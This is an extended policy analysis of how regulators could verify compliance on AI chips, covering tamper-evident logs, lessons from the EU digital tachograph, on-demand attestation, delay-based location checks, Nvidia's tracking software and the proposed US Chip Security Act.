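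Other assumptions favour the regulator. A snapshot taken before a run passes the legal limit is not incriminating, because the developer could have stopped there. The figures therefore apply to a run that reaches twice the limit, and a regulator who wants to catch runs at the limit needs roughly twice as many inspections. If several owners each contributed a few chips to a shared run, the verifier would have to treat all their chips as one fleet, which takes many more inspections. The calculation also assumes that the list of chips is complete and that inspectors will recognise a disabled log.

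Three years later, Ansari still ranked cryptographic proof of training among the least mature mechanisms he reviewed and among those a treaty would need most. Petrie and colleagues instead proposed putting a second processor in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip, where it could observe the instructions and data going in and out and sign statements about them. A verifier might then not need to repeat any training, but would have to trust the enclosure completely. Shavit's design can tolerate weaker hardware because inspectors look for physical tampering afterwards.

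Both designs need trustworthy firmware. Shavit cites Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining as a precedent for enforcing this with firmware signatures, but Nvidia undid that limit by signing the wrong driver.

### Storage, readers and wiped chips

An ordinary event log is small. Ma and Tsudik put the security overhead of Schneier and Kelsey's method at 512 bits, or 64 bytes, per entry. A chip that made 100 entries a day for five years would need about 12 megabytes for that overhead, plus space for the entries themselves.

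Weight snapshots take far more space. Their hashes take up little more than a kilobyte per chip per year, but the owner also has to keep the shards. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so nine snapshots in 90 days could fill up to 720 gigabytes, or 72 petabytes for 100,000 chips. The full copies of the model in the transcripts may take terabytes each. The owner needs to keep all this only until the verifier has had a chance to inspect it, so frequent inspections would reduce storage costs.

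Schneier and Kelsey assumed that the log would never run out of space. If a full log overwrote its oldest entries, an owner could restart a chip thousands of times to fill the log and erase an incriminating entry. The chip should instead stop until someone moves the old entries to other storage. Crosby and Wallach's tree lets a log's keeper delete entries of an agreed kind and prove that no others are missing. When Crosby and Wallach deleted all but 1.9% of the events from a log of four million, the log shrank to 2.3% of its original size. Verifiers must finish any checks that depend on the unwanted entries before the keeper deletes them.

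Different readers may need different parts of the log. In Schneier and Kelsey's design, the chip encrypts each entry with a separate key that depends on the entry's type. The authority that holds the first key can give an inspector the keys to entries about firmware changes and power gaps while withholding the keys to operation counts, which reveal more about the owner's work. These keys let inspectors read entries but not change them.

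A chip may also reach the inspector with no working keys. In Petrie and colleagues' design, an attempt to open the enclosure erases every secret on the chip, including its signing key, and can also burn out enough fuses to disable the chip permanently. The log remains readable if a copy survives elsewhere, and a verifier who has the first key can still check its tags. But the counter may be unreadable, in which case the verifier can't tell whether the end of the log is missing unless another chip or a licence request holds a recent hash.

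An owner with an incriminating log might therefore wipe the chip and blame a fault. A regulator could count each wiped chip as a finding until the owner explains it, and compare the number of wiped chips with the normal failure rate. To hide the run in the table's third row, an owner would have to wipe about 3,800 chips. If faults normally wipe one chip in 200, a monthly sample of 63 would usually include no wiped chips or one. After the cover-up, it would include two or three on average, and the regulator would see the excess within a few months. If the owner wiped only the ten chips that had relayed data between pods, the regulator would not detect it from this comparison.

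## The EU digital tachograph: a compliance log read on demand

EU law limits how long professional drivers may drive and sets how much they must rest, and a device called a tachograph records both. Older models mark a waxed paper disc, but since May 2006 new lorries and coaches have needed a digital version, which stores encrypted data. Inspectors read this compliance log at the roadside or at the company's premises, and the tachograph sends no regular reports to the authorities. Inspectors might read the log on an AI chip in much the same way.

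### From the gearbox to the inspector

A driver starts a trip by putting her personal card into the vehicle unit, the part of the tachograph in the cab. A sensor at the gearbox sends the unit an encrypted signal when the lorry moves, and the unit records that time as driving. When she stops, she selects rest or other work. The unit stores the records in its own memory and on her card, so anyone who altered one copy would also have to alter the other to hide the change.

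Her company has to download the card every 28 days and keep the data for at least a year. If an inspector stops her near Basel on the way back into the EU, she has to produce records for that day and the previous 56. Until the end of 2024, the requirement covered the previous 28 days instead of 56, according to the *TRACE 2 Enforcement Guidance Document on Regulation (EU) No 165/2014*, which four transport organisations and consultancies (CORTE, ETF, IRU and SQUARIS) wrote for the European Commission.

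Four types of card control who can do what with the tachograph.

| Card | Holder | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Driver card | One driver | Identifies the driver and stores a copy of the records |
| Company card | The transport company | Downloads the vehicle unit's data and locks it against other companies |
| Workshop card | An approved workshop | Calibrates the tachograph |
| Control card | An inspector | Opens the records and decrypts data sent by radio |

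The European Commission's *Impact Assessment on measures enhancing the effectiveness and efficiency of the tachograph* (2011) reports that European police and inspection bodies attributed about 40% of tachograph fraud to misused driver cards. Some drivers borrowed a colleague's card, and others reported theirs lost and obtained a second one from another country. The EU has a system for comparing national lists of cards, but in 2011 two countries had not joined it and another answered fewer than 70% of requests. Regulators in several countries would have the same difficulty keeping a common list of chips.

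Approved workshops install and calibrate the tachograph. They also seal its vulnerable connections, including the one between the sensor and the gearbox, and replace the seals at least every two years. But transport companies are the workshops' customers, and some own a workshop. An estimated 30% of the workshops that serviced the older paper models had been involved in fraud, and the authorities tried to exclude those workshops when approving others for the digital version.

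Ordinary audits of workshops seldom expose fraud. Dutch inspectors had more success by turning up at random just after a calibration and asking the workshop to repeat it. A chip regulator could use this method on the technicians who replace failed chips in a pod, since anyone authorised to add a chip could also add one that doesn't belong there.

In 2011 the EU had no minimum standard for tachograph seals. Some were easy to forge, and fakes were sold online. Some operators sealed parts that did not need seals, to avoid fines from inspectors who did not know the rules. Since March 2022, workshops have had to use independently certified seals on smart tachographs, the newest generation.

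### A second source of motion data

Encryption protects a record only after the tachograph has made it. If somebody interferes with the motion sensor, the unit may receive a signal that the lorry is standing still and record a rest period while the driver is on the motorway. The unit then encrypts and stores the false entry like any other. By 2011, companies openly sold products for this purpose, so a haulier needed no technical skill to use one. Police and inspection bodies thought such interference made up around 30% of tachograph offences, but they had no counts to support the figure.

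Interference can leave clues in the data, such as a lorry that appears to stop instantly from full speed. The smart tachograph, compulsory in new vehicles since June 2019, added a more direct check, using satellite positions as a second source of motion data. If the gearbox sensor shows the lorry as stationary while the satellite receiver shows it travelling at 80 km/h, the unit records a "vehicle motion conflict". To avoid this, a cheat has to falsify both sources so that they agree.

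Satellite signals can also be faked, so the second version of the smart tachograph, compulsory in new vehicles since August 2023, can check that a signal comes from Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system. Galileo's authentication service was not ready when the first units went on sale, so they lacked this check and needed a workshop update later.

A conflict between the two sources gives an inspector a reason to look closer, which a falsified reading from a lone sensor would not. The conflict does not prove fraud, because sensors break down and a lorry on a ferry moves while its gearbox is still.

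The same reasoning applies to a chip that logs how much arithmetic it has done. The log's hashes and keys protect the number once it is written, but they can't show whether the counter was right. A designer could add a separate circuit that measures traffic on the chip's links. If the counter showed almost no work in a week when the links ran at full speed for six days, the chip would log a conflict. The two measurements should not depend on the same firmware.

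### Reading a lorry by radio

Smart tachographs also have a short-range radio, so inspectors can check a lorry without stopping it. The inspector puts a control card into a reader and points the reader at the windscreen from the roadside or a patrol car. The reader requests a short encrypted summary, which the tachograph updates every 60 seconds. The first version of the smart tachograph sends 19 values and the second sends 25.

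| Subject | Examples | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Registration plate, current speed | Both |
| Cards | Driving without a valid card, inserting a card while driving | Both |
| Faults and possible tampering | Sensor fault, motion conflict, power interruptions, latest attempted security breach | Both |
| Calibration | The two most recent calibrations | Both |
| Position | Time of the last authenticated satellite position | Second only |
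| Driving time | Continuous, daily, weekly and fortnightly totals | Second only |

Many of the values are yes-or-no answers about the last ten days. The value for speeding is "yes" whether the tachograph recorded one incident or fifty, and the summary doesn't include when or where they happened or the driver's identity.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799* (2016), which sets the technical rules, allows inspectors to use the summary only to choose which vehicles to stop. A suspicious value can't lead to an automatic fine. An inspector has to stop the lorry and confirm the problem first.

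EU law also allows the authorities to store the data only for the duration of the roadside check, and they must delete it within three hours of receiving it unless it indicates possible manipulation or misuse. If they then inspect the lorry and don't confirm the suspicion, they must delete that data too.

A driver might try to avoid the check by covering the antenna, so the rules make it an offence to mask or disconnect it. This means that an inspector can learn something from a lorry that doesn't answer. Workshop tests require the radio to answer more than 99% of the time at distances of 2 to 10 metres. Suppose 1% of lorries with smart tachographs have a masked antenna, and the others fail to answer 1% of the time. The probability that a silent lorry has a masked antenna is then:

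P(masked | no answer) = (0.01 × 1) / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.50

One failed reading raises the probability of tampering from 1% to about 50%. On a busy road, the radio would probably fail more often than in a workshop. If intact units failed 10% of the time, a failed reading would raise that probability to only about 9%, so the inspector should try again before stopping the lorry. Older tachographs have no such radio, so the inspector also needs to know which model the lorry is supposed to have.

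The radio check took years to come into use. The EU's research centre commissioned a prototype and showed it to visitors in May 2016, according to *Proof of Concept (PoC) of the remote interrogation for the smart tachograph* (2017). New lorries had the radio from June 2019, but countries had until August 2024 to give their inspectors readers. Dutch inspectors started using them in August 2021 and Polish inspectors in November 2021. At the deadline, Hungarian police still had none and Lithuania expected its first the following year, according to *EU-wide remote tachograph implementation delayed in some countries* (2024), on the transport news site trans.info. An audit feature on AI chips would also be useless until inspectors had the equipment to read it.

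Old devices also stayed in service for years. In 2021 and 2022, 17% of the vehicles inspectors checked at the roadside still had no digital tachograph, about fifteen years after the device became compulsory in new vehicles. The EU eventually ordered owners to replace old tachographs in vehicles that cross borders, by December 2024 for paper and early digital models and by August 2025 for the first smart version.

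### What inspectors check and find

Each EU country must check at least 3% of drivers' working days. In 2021 and 2022, countries checked an average of 4.7%, or 111.7 million working days, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)405* (2024). Romania checked 21.3%, while six countries missed the minimum. The table compares these figures with earlier ones from the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2023).

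| | 2017–2018 | 2019–2020 | 2021–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working days checked | 5.4% | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| Checked at the roadside / at premises | 73% / 27% | 60% / 40% | 53% / 47% |
| Offences per 100 days checked at the roadside | 2.11 | 1.82 | 2.11 |
| Offences per 100 days checked at premises | 4.35 | 2.59 | 3.81 |

The 53% and 47% are probably averages of each country's own shares. The same report counts 39.3 million working days checked at premises, only 35% of the EU total.

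Inspectors at company premises found about 80% more offences per working day than those at the roadside. The Commission attributes this to inspectors choosing which companies to visit, while roadside checks are random. But the two kinds of check also find different offences. Missing records of driving time made up nearly a third of the offences at premises, while almost half of those at the roadside concerned driving times, breaks and rest. The higher rate therefore doesn't show that visits to premises are better at finding manipulated tachographs.

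Countries' detection rates ranged from 0.08 to 12.40, according to the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2024)405* (2024). Much of this 155-fold difference probably comes from how inspectors choose vehicles, how they count offences and how well they know the equipment. Drivers in one country are unlikely to break the rules 155 times as often as those in another, especially when many of them work across borders.

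Training seems to matter a great deal. The 2011 assessment cites a study in which 258 British officers carried out most of their country's checks, while 5,937 officers took part in checks in Germany. The study credited the British officers' training and equipment. Across the EU, the number of officers involved in checks rose to about 60,000 in 2021 and 2022, but the number trained to analyse digital records fell from 20,058 to 17,081, and the number of devices for analysing those records fell from 13,031 to 8,336.

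These figures come from before most countries had radio readers. National authorities had until September 2025 to submit their data for 2023 and 2024.

### Estimating how many tachographs are manipulated

About 12% of the 3.03 million offences that inspectors found in 2021 and 2022, or roughly 360,000, concerned the recording equipment. That is roughly one for every 300 working days checked. But the category combines manipulation and misuse with equipment that doesn't work properly, so a manipulation rate can't be calculated from it.

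The 2011 assessment contains several estimates, which rest on very different methods.

| Estimate | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| About 3% of vehicles checked | Divide 300,000 equipment offences by nine million roadside checks in 2007 and 2008 | Combines random and targeted checks, and manipulation with other misuse |
| 10–20% of British roadside checks | Results that British authorities gave to European police and inspection bodies | Officers may have stopped mainly suspicious lorries |
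| 2% of the whole fleet | The Commission's working assumption | Not a measurement |

In the third estimate, the Commission equated 2% of the fleet with 45,000 vehicles. That implies a fleet of 2.25 million, but the same document gives the number of vehicles with tachographs as around six million. All three estimates also predate the satellite check, so they are a poor guide to manipulation today.

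The British figure is the highest, but it may not mean that British lorries were worse. The Commission warned against applying results from targeted checks to the whole fleet. To see how large the error can be, suppose 2,000 of 100,000 lorries have manipulated tachographs, and a radio check flags half of these as suspicious, along with 5% of the others.

| | Manipulated | Honest | Share manipulated |
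|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 4,900 | 17% |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 93,100 | 1.1% |
| Whole fleet | 2,000 | 98,000 | 2% |

If inspectors stop 1,000 flagged lorries and recognise every manipulated tachograph, they find about 170. If they stop 1,000 lorries at random, they find about 20. Targeting is the better way to catch cheats, but applying its 17% rate to the whole fleet of 100,000 would suggest that 17,000 lorries had manipulated tachographs, more than eight times the true number.

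The share of flagged lorries that are manipulated can also change when the fleet doesn't. If better software cut false flags from 5% of unmanipulated lorries to 1%, the reported rate would triple to about half, without any more tampering.

Targeted checks can find high rates of infringement, as a joint operation in November 2025 shows. The European Labour Authority, an EU agency that helps countries enforce labour rules across borders, coordinated inspections in 13 countries. Inspectors used radio readers and national databases to choose vehicles. They checked 368 vehicles, found 376 infringements and reported only 56 inspections as clean, according to trans.info's *Break the rules?*. If all the remaining vehicles had at least one infringement, the rate was 85%, although countries may have defined a clean inspection differently. By comparison, the 2011 assessment found that about 9% of vehicles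 checked were breaking the driving and rest rules. The 2025 inspections uncovered serious cases, including a complex manipulation device in Germany whose user had to pay a €30,000 deposit. Because the checks were targeted, the results can't be used to estimate how common such devices are.

Random checks can understate the rate of tachograph tampering, because the devices used to tamper are often hard to reach at the roadside. A workshop can find them, so sending a few randomly chosen lorries to one would show how much the roadside checks miss.

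A regulator can combine the two kinds of check if it keeps their results separate. In the example, it would estimate the manipulation rate for flagged and unflagged lorries, then multiply each rate by the number of lorries in that group. This gives about 1,000 manipulated tachographs in each group, or 2,000 altogether. The estimate requires inspecting some lorries that look normal.

That may be hard to defend in a budget. The Commission wants better targeting to reduce what it calls unnecessary clean checks, meaning those that find no offence. This makes sense for catching offenders, but a regulator who inspects only suspicious chips will have no sound estimate of the evasion rate. A sound estimate also requires inspecting chips that aren't under suspicion, and some of those checks will be clean.

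The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/907* (2026) introduces a new reporting form for 2027 and 2028, which should produce better European data. Countries will have to report the numbers of checks triggered by a company's risk rating, clean checks and radio readers. The form also lists manipulation and misuse separately from faulty equipment.

### How far the comparison with chips goes

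An AI chip could keep a short summary like the one a tachograph sends by radio, recording recent power gaps, blocked connections and failed firmware checks. Inspectors could read it in seconds and choose which chips to examine closely. The summary would have to cover the whole period since the last inspection, not just ten days. A lorry may pass inspectors many times a year, but a chip might be inspected once a year at most, so with a ten-day window an owner could tamper with it in January and have a clean summary by February.

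Lorries also have to use public roads, where police can read a tachograph without asking the company first. AI chips run inside private buildings, and the owner decides who comes in. A chip regulator therefore needs a legal right to enter at short notice to make its inspections as unexpected as roadside checks.

Unlike a link limit on a chip, a tachograph records violations without preventing them. If a driver exceeds the driving-time limit, the lorry keeps going and the tachograph stores the evidence. About half of the offences in 2021 and 2022 concerned driving times, breaks and rest, and inspectors could find many of them because the tachograph had worked. A working link limit would stop the forbidden connection, so the chip would have no completed violation to record. Chip inspectors would find far fewer offences, and those they did find would more often involve tampering. A low offence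 rate would therefore be almost as hard to interpret as a lack of any reports.

Truck owners also differ from the owners of AI chips. In 2011 the EU had about 600,000 road haulage companies, most with fewer than ten employees. A small haulier who wants to cheat will probably buy a ready-made device, which the police can also buy and learn to recognise. A large AI developer could pay its own engineers to develop a method and keep it secret, so inspectors might have nothing to study.

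The smaller number of chip owners also helps the regulator. Inspectors visited 84,128 transport companies in 2021 and 2022, equal to about 9% of the number of haulage and passenger companies the Commission counted in 2011. If most AI chips belong to a few dozen companies, a regulator could visit all of them every year.

A treaty on AI chips would still need to settle in advance who can punish an offence and who can start a cross-border inspection, because an owner could tamper with chips in one country and then move them to another. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a country could not penalise a tachograph offence committed in another country, even if its own inspectors discovered it. EU lawmakers changed the rules on these penalties in 2024, according to the European Parliament's *Minimum requirements on minimum breaks and daily and weekly rest periods*. The European Labour Authority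 still can't start cross-border inspections on its own initiative, and the Commission planned to propose stronger powers for it in 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Strengthening the European Labour Authority* (2026).

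## Asking a chip to prove its state on demand

A tachograph's radio sends its summary only when an inspector's reader requests it. A verifier could similarly use on-demand attestation to check whether an AI chip's rule is switched on.

### One request and one reply

Suppose the verifier wants to check a chip with a link limit.

1. The verifier generates a long random number that it has never used before and sends it to the chip.
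2. The chip gathers its measurements, which are hashes of its firmware and a list of its settings, such as whether the link limit is on and which chips belong to the pod.
3. The chip uses its attestation key to sign the random number, its identity and the measurements together.
4. The verifier checks each part of the reply against its own records.

| Part of the reply | What the verifier compares it with | What a mismatch suggests |
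|---|---|---|
| Signature | The public key that the manufacturer certified for this chip | The reply came from some other machine |
| Random number | The number it has just sent | The owner replayed an old reply |
| Identity | The list of chips and the list of rejected keys | Another chip answered |
| Firmware hash | The hashes of approved versions | Somebody altered the firmware or never updated it |
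| Settings | The settings that the rule requires | Somebody switched off the limit |

The random number, called a nonce, lets the verifier check that the reply is new. Without it, the owner could save a good reply in January, remove the limit in February and send the January reply whenever the verifier asked.

A valid reply proves that a device holding this chip's attestation key has just signed a report listing approved firmware and settings. If the owner has extracted the key, as researchers did with several server processors, that device may be an ordinary computer.

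Even if the key is safe, the report covers only what the chip measures. Devices commonly hash their firmware as they start up, so malicious code that enters a running chip later may leave the hash unchanged. A change to the circuits would also leave it unchanged. Approved firmware may also have a flaw that only the owner knows about.

Attestation is much better at finding unpatched chips. Once the manufacturer patches a flaw, the verifier removes the old version from its approved list, and the next round of requests identifies every connected chip that still runs it. A random inspection could only estimate how many there are.

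### The time between two checks

If requests always arrive on the first of the month, an owner can load altered firmware on the second and restore the approved version on the last day. Random dates make this riskier. Suppose the owner bypasses the limit on 30 days of the year. One request on a random day has an 8% chance of falling on one of those days. With twelve requests on independently chosen days, the chance that at least one does is 64%.

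The deadline for replying must also be too short for the owner to restore the approved firmware first. A large server generally takes minutes to restart, so the verifier could require a reply within seconds.

The chip can also provide some evidence about what happened between checks. If each reply includes a count of restarts, and the count is 41 in both March and April, the chip did not restart between those checks, so it did not load different firmware at start-up. If the count has risen to 43, the verifier can ask for the log entries about the two restarts. This works only if the owner can't tamper with the counter.

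How much a clean report should reassure the regulator depends on how often a cheat can forge one. In the earlier example, one clean report from a self-test that caught 80% of breaks cut the regulator's suspicion from 10% to 2.2%. Now suppose that whoever breaks the limit can also forge the report in half of cases. Those cases always produce a clean report, and the other half produce one 20% of the time. A broken limit therefore gives a clean report with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6:

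P(broken | clean report) = (0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.06 / 0.96 ≈ 0.063

One clean report lowers the suspicion only to about 6%. Asking again hardly helps, because an owner who can forge one report can forge the next, and the suspicion never falls below 5.3% however many clean reports the chip gives. Inspectors learn more by then examining the chip with a different method, one that has an independent 50% chance of exposing the break. If they find nothing, the suspicion falls to about 3%.

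### Three ways to ask

A verifier can send the request over a network, which costs almost nothing per chip and can reach a whole fleet in a day. This works only if the chips are connected, and an owner who wants to avoid the request can disconnect them.

An inspector can instead bring a reader into the data centre and connect it to the server. This works where chips have no outside connection, and the inspector can match the reply to the serial number on the chip. The inspector should first disconnect the server from the building's network, because a compromised server could otherwise forward the request to an intact chip elsewhere, much as in the TEE.fail attack.

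The third trigger is the renewal of an offline licence. When the allowance runs low, the chip prepares a renewal request that includes an attestation. The request also shows that the chip still exists and that somebody wants to use it. If 100,000 chips have 90-day licences, the regulator receives about 1,100 of these requests a day without asking for them.

The owner chooses when to start a renewal, so the request may not reflect the chip's current state. Each licence could carry a random number for the chip to sign in its next request, but this would prove only that the request is newer than the last licence. The owner could still prepare the request on the first day, tamper with the chip on the second and send the stored request three months later. To prevent this, the regulator can answer each request with a new random number and issue the licence only after the chip has signed that number.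 Somebody then has to carry two more messages if the site has no connection.

| Trigger | Who starts it | Needs a network? | What happens if the chip stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote request | Verifier | Yes | Nothing, unless the law sets a penalty |
| Carried reader | Inspector | No | The inspector is there to find out why |
| Licence renewal | Owner | No, a person can carry the files | The chip slows down or stops when the licence runs out |

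An owner who has disabled the licence check can keep using the chip without requesting renewals, but the missing requests will look suspicious. To appear normal, the owner has to keep requesting licences the chip no longer needs, with a convincing attestation in each request.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

A verifier can also time a chip's reply to work out the farthest away it could be. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a signal, the chip replies with its authenticated identity, and the server times the exchange. According to the same article, satellite positioning would not work well because the signals are too weak to get through data centre walls and are easy to fake.

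Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond (ms), so:

maximum distance = 200 km per ms × round-trip time / 2

If the round trip takes 10 ms, the signal traveled for at most 5 ms each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server.

A chip's owner can delay its reply to a server but can't make the signal travel faster than light, so the owner can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. Suppose an export licence places a chip in southern Malaysia and the server is in Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is more than 1,900 km from the server, so a round trip through fibre would take at least 19 ms, and a reply within 10 ms rules Hainan out. A cautious verifier would allow for radio signals, which travel at up to 300 km per ms, but a reply within 10 ms would still place the chip within 1,500 km of the server.

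Data centres near a border need much faster replies. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from China, so a chip's reply to a server there could rule out a move across the border only if the round trip took less than about 1.4 ms. The measured time also includes the time the chip takes to sign its reply, and each millisecond of signing adds 100 km to the chip's maximum possible distance. Congestion and indirect cable routes can only lengthen the measured time, so the verifier should repeat the test and use the shortest result.

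Estimates of the method's accuracy differ for this reason. TechSpot cites a former engineer, Tim Fist, who expected it to identify the country a chip is in. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for a bill of that name, gives about 50 miles (80 km). A signal takes about 0.8 ms to travel that distance and back, so this accuracy would require a server close to the data centre and a chip that replied almost instantly. Transformer cites an estimate by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total.

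The method locates the attestation key, which is normally inside the chip. If an owner extracts the key and puts it on a computer in Malaysia, that computer can answer promptly while the chip works in China.

### When a chip does not answer

A chip that doesn't answer may be in storage, broken, disconnected or hidden, and the verifier can't tell which. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 chips are hidden and never answer, while 3% of the others fail to answer for innocent reasons. Then 3,970 chips don't answer, and if the verifier accused the owner of each one of hiding it, about three-quarters of the accusations would be false.

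The regulator can improve those odds by giving owners time to explain. If they reconnect or produce 90% of the innocent chips within two weeks, 1,297 silent chips remain, and about 77% of those are hidden. A rule for escalation could work like this, with deadlines that a regulator would adjust to experience:

1. **First day:** The verifier repeats the request several times, in case the network was at fault.
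2. **By day 14:** The owner reconnects the chip, or declares it stored or broken and says where it is.
3. **By day 30:** An inspector visits, questions stored and disconnected chips with a reader, and collects the dead ones.
4. **After day 30:** A chip that nobody has produced counts as a finding, and the regulator can refuse the owner new chips and licences.

A reply that suggests tampering, such as a single identity answering from two places, should go straight to an inspection. So should an unusually large number of silent chips, because two weeks is long enough for a big training run. A run of 10^25 operations that takes 4,000 H100s 30 days would take about 8,600 of them 14 days. If an owner of 100,000 chips disconnected that many, the silent share would rise from 3% to about 11%.

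Refusing to sell a customer new chips, the last step, already has a commercial precedent. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that the company had put Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore, on a no-sale list after some inspections of shipments were blocked. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Huang had said weeks earlier that Nvidia had studied Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of its processors. Authorities in the United States and Singapore are investigating Megaspeed over suspected smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang said that Nvidia had found no proof. A count shows only where chips were on the day of the count, and the seller needs continued access to repeat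 it.

### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia already has software that can estimate where its chips are. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported in December 2025 that the software estimated location from the delay in communications with Nvidia's servers, and that customers would be able to choose whether to install it. Nvidia planned to support its Blackwell chips first because they have better attestation features.

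The product, Fleet Intelligence, collects much more than location. It gathers each chip's power use, temperature, configuration and network delay, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*, a Vietnamese report based on The Register. The chip's built-in certificate authenticates this data, and the software sends it to a verification server at Nvidia. Running the software continuously is therefore closer to reported compliance than to on-demand attestation.

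The software can't disable a chip. Jacobs writes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it is unlikely to do much against smuggling, because operators could decline to install it.

Nvidia has since made it compulsory for some customers. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, although Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every user. On 30 November, Nvidia extended the requirement to AI cloud providers outside the United States that rent out its chips, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026). The Commerce Department would be able to use the results in audits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the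 requirement covers only some overseas providers and that Nvidia will check customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for providers that do not comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about as many as one leading AI developer may use, and fewer than the 140,000 that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund estimates smugglers took to China in 2024. The requirement also works best on companies that want to keep buying from Nvidia. An IAPS researcher told Transformer that smugglers often use shell companies that resell the chips and then disappear. Such a company has no future orders to lose, and whoever receives the chips can leave the software off. A regulator would notice only by comparing the enrolled chips with a list from the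 factory.

Nvidia's statements about diversion have changed. In 2025 Huang said there was no evidence of it. In October 2026 the company called the known cases insignificant, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). At the December hearing Huang conceded that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, and blamed a supply chain too complicated to track. A delay check avoids some of that complication because it locates the chip directly, no matter how many companies have resold it.

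### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers want to make such checks a condition of export. A bipartisan group introduced the Chip Security Act in the House of Representatives on 15 May 2025, as Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*.

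Supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In July, a Senate amendment to the defence bill would have included the measure, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report republished by the office of Senator Jim Banks, a sponsor of a related bill. By November the Senate's version included it, and the House Democratic leader promised to work to keep it there, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The administration had not endorsed the measure. Congress was still considering it on 3 December, when Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quoted one advocate who put the chance of at least a couple of the pending chip measures passing at up to 65%.

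In June 2026 the bill's House sponsor offered a revised version for the defence bill. Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would give the Secretary of Commerce a year to require a security mechanism for exported AI chips that can reliably verify whether somebody has diverted them. The mechanism could be a periodic audit at the customer's site, a delay check with a landmark server, or a periodic statement from a trusted company that all the chips are accounted for. The amendment calls this last option an attestation, although the statement comes from a company rather than a chip.

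Under the same text, the final rule may require a report to the Commerce Department whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still where it should be, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs. It may also require reports of evidence of tampering. This is stricter than the duty described by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which requires companies to notify the authorities only if they have credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Under that weaker duty, the government might never learn of a chip that merely stopped responding.

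The June text of the bill states that nothing in the section directs the Secretary to require features that could hinder a chip's operation, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area. This is weaker than the explicit ban that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund describes. The text also rules out a mandate for location checks that need new hardware, and exempts chips inside the United States. Because the bill does not require a way to disable chips, a smuggled chip would keep working after a check had exposed it. The bill therefore provides oversight without enforcement in the chip, which is the reverse of silent enforcement.

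The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version of the bill would cost the Commerce Department $12 million over 2026–2031 for ten additional staff, who would write regulations, process licences, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. CBO does not list inspecting chips among their tasks, so companies would presumably have to carry out most of the checks themselves.

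### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former chip designer who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing. Foster gave this account to MIT Technology Review, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

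Supporters also point to a working demonstration on H100 chips, which *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) cites as evidence that the method is practical. IAPS researchers estimated that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million. Two sources told Reuters that Alphabet already locates its own AI chips in a similar way (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*). Six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology also back the bill (Slashdot, *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*), though they may expect to gain business from it.

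This evidence makes it hard to argue that the measurement is impossible. It is weaker evidence that the check would work against an owner trying to defeat it, because Alphabet has no reason to deceive itself about its own chips. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that smugglers could route location signals through other computers or disable them, so the burden would fall mainly on honest companies. Rerouting would not defeat a well-designed delay check, because a detour makes the chip look farther away. Disabling the signals would work unless the regulator treated a missing response as a reason to investigate.

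Hoefer also objects that knowing a chip's location means little without knowing who uses it. A processor in Singapore might serve an American company, or an intermediary with ties to China might control it. A delay check can't distinguish these cases. It also wouldn't show whether a link limit on the same chip still worked, unless the signed reply included the firmware and settings.

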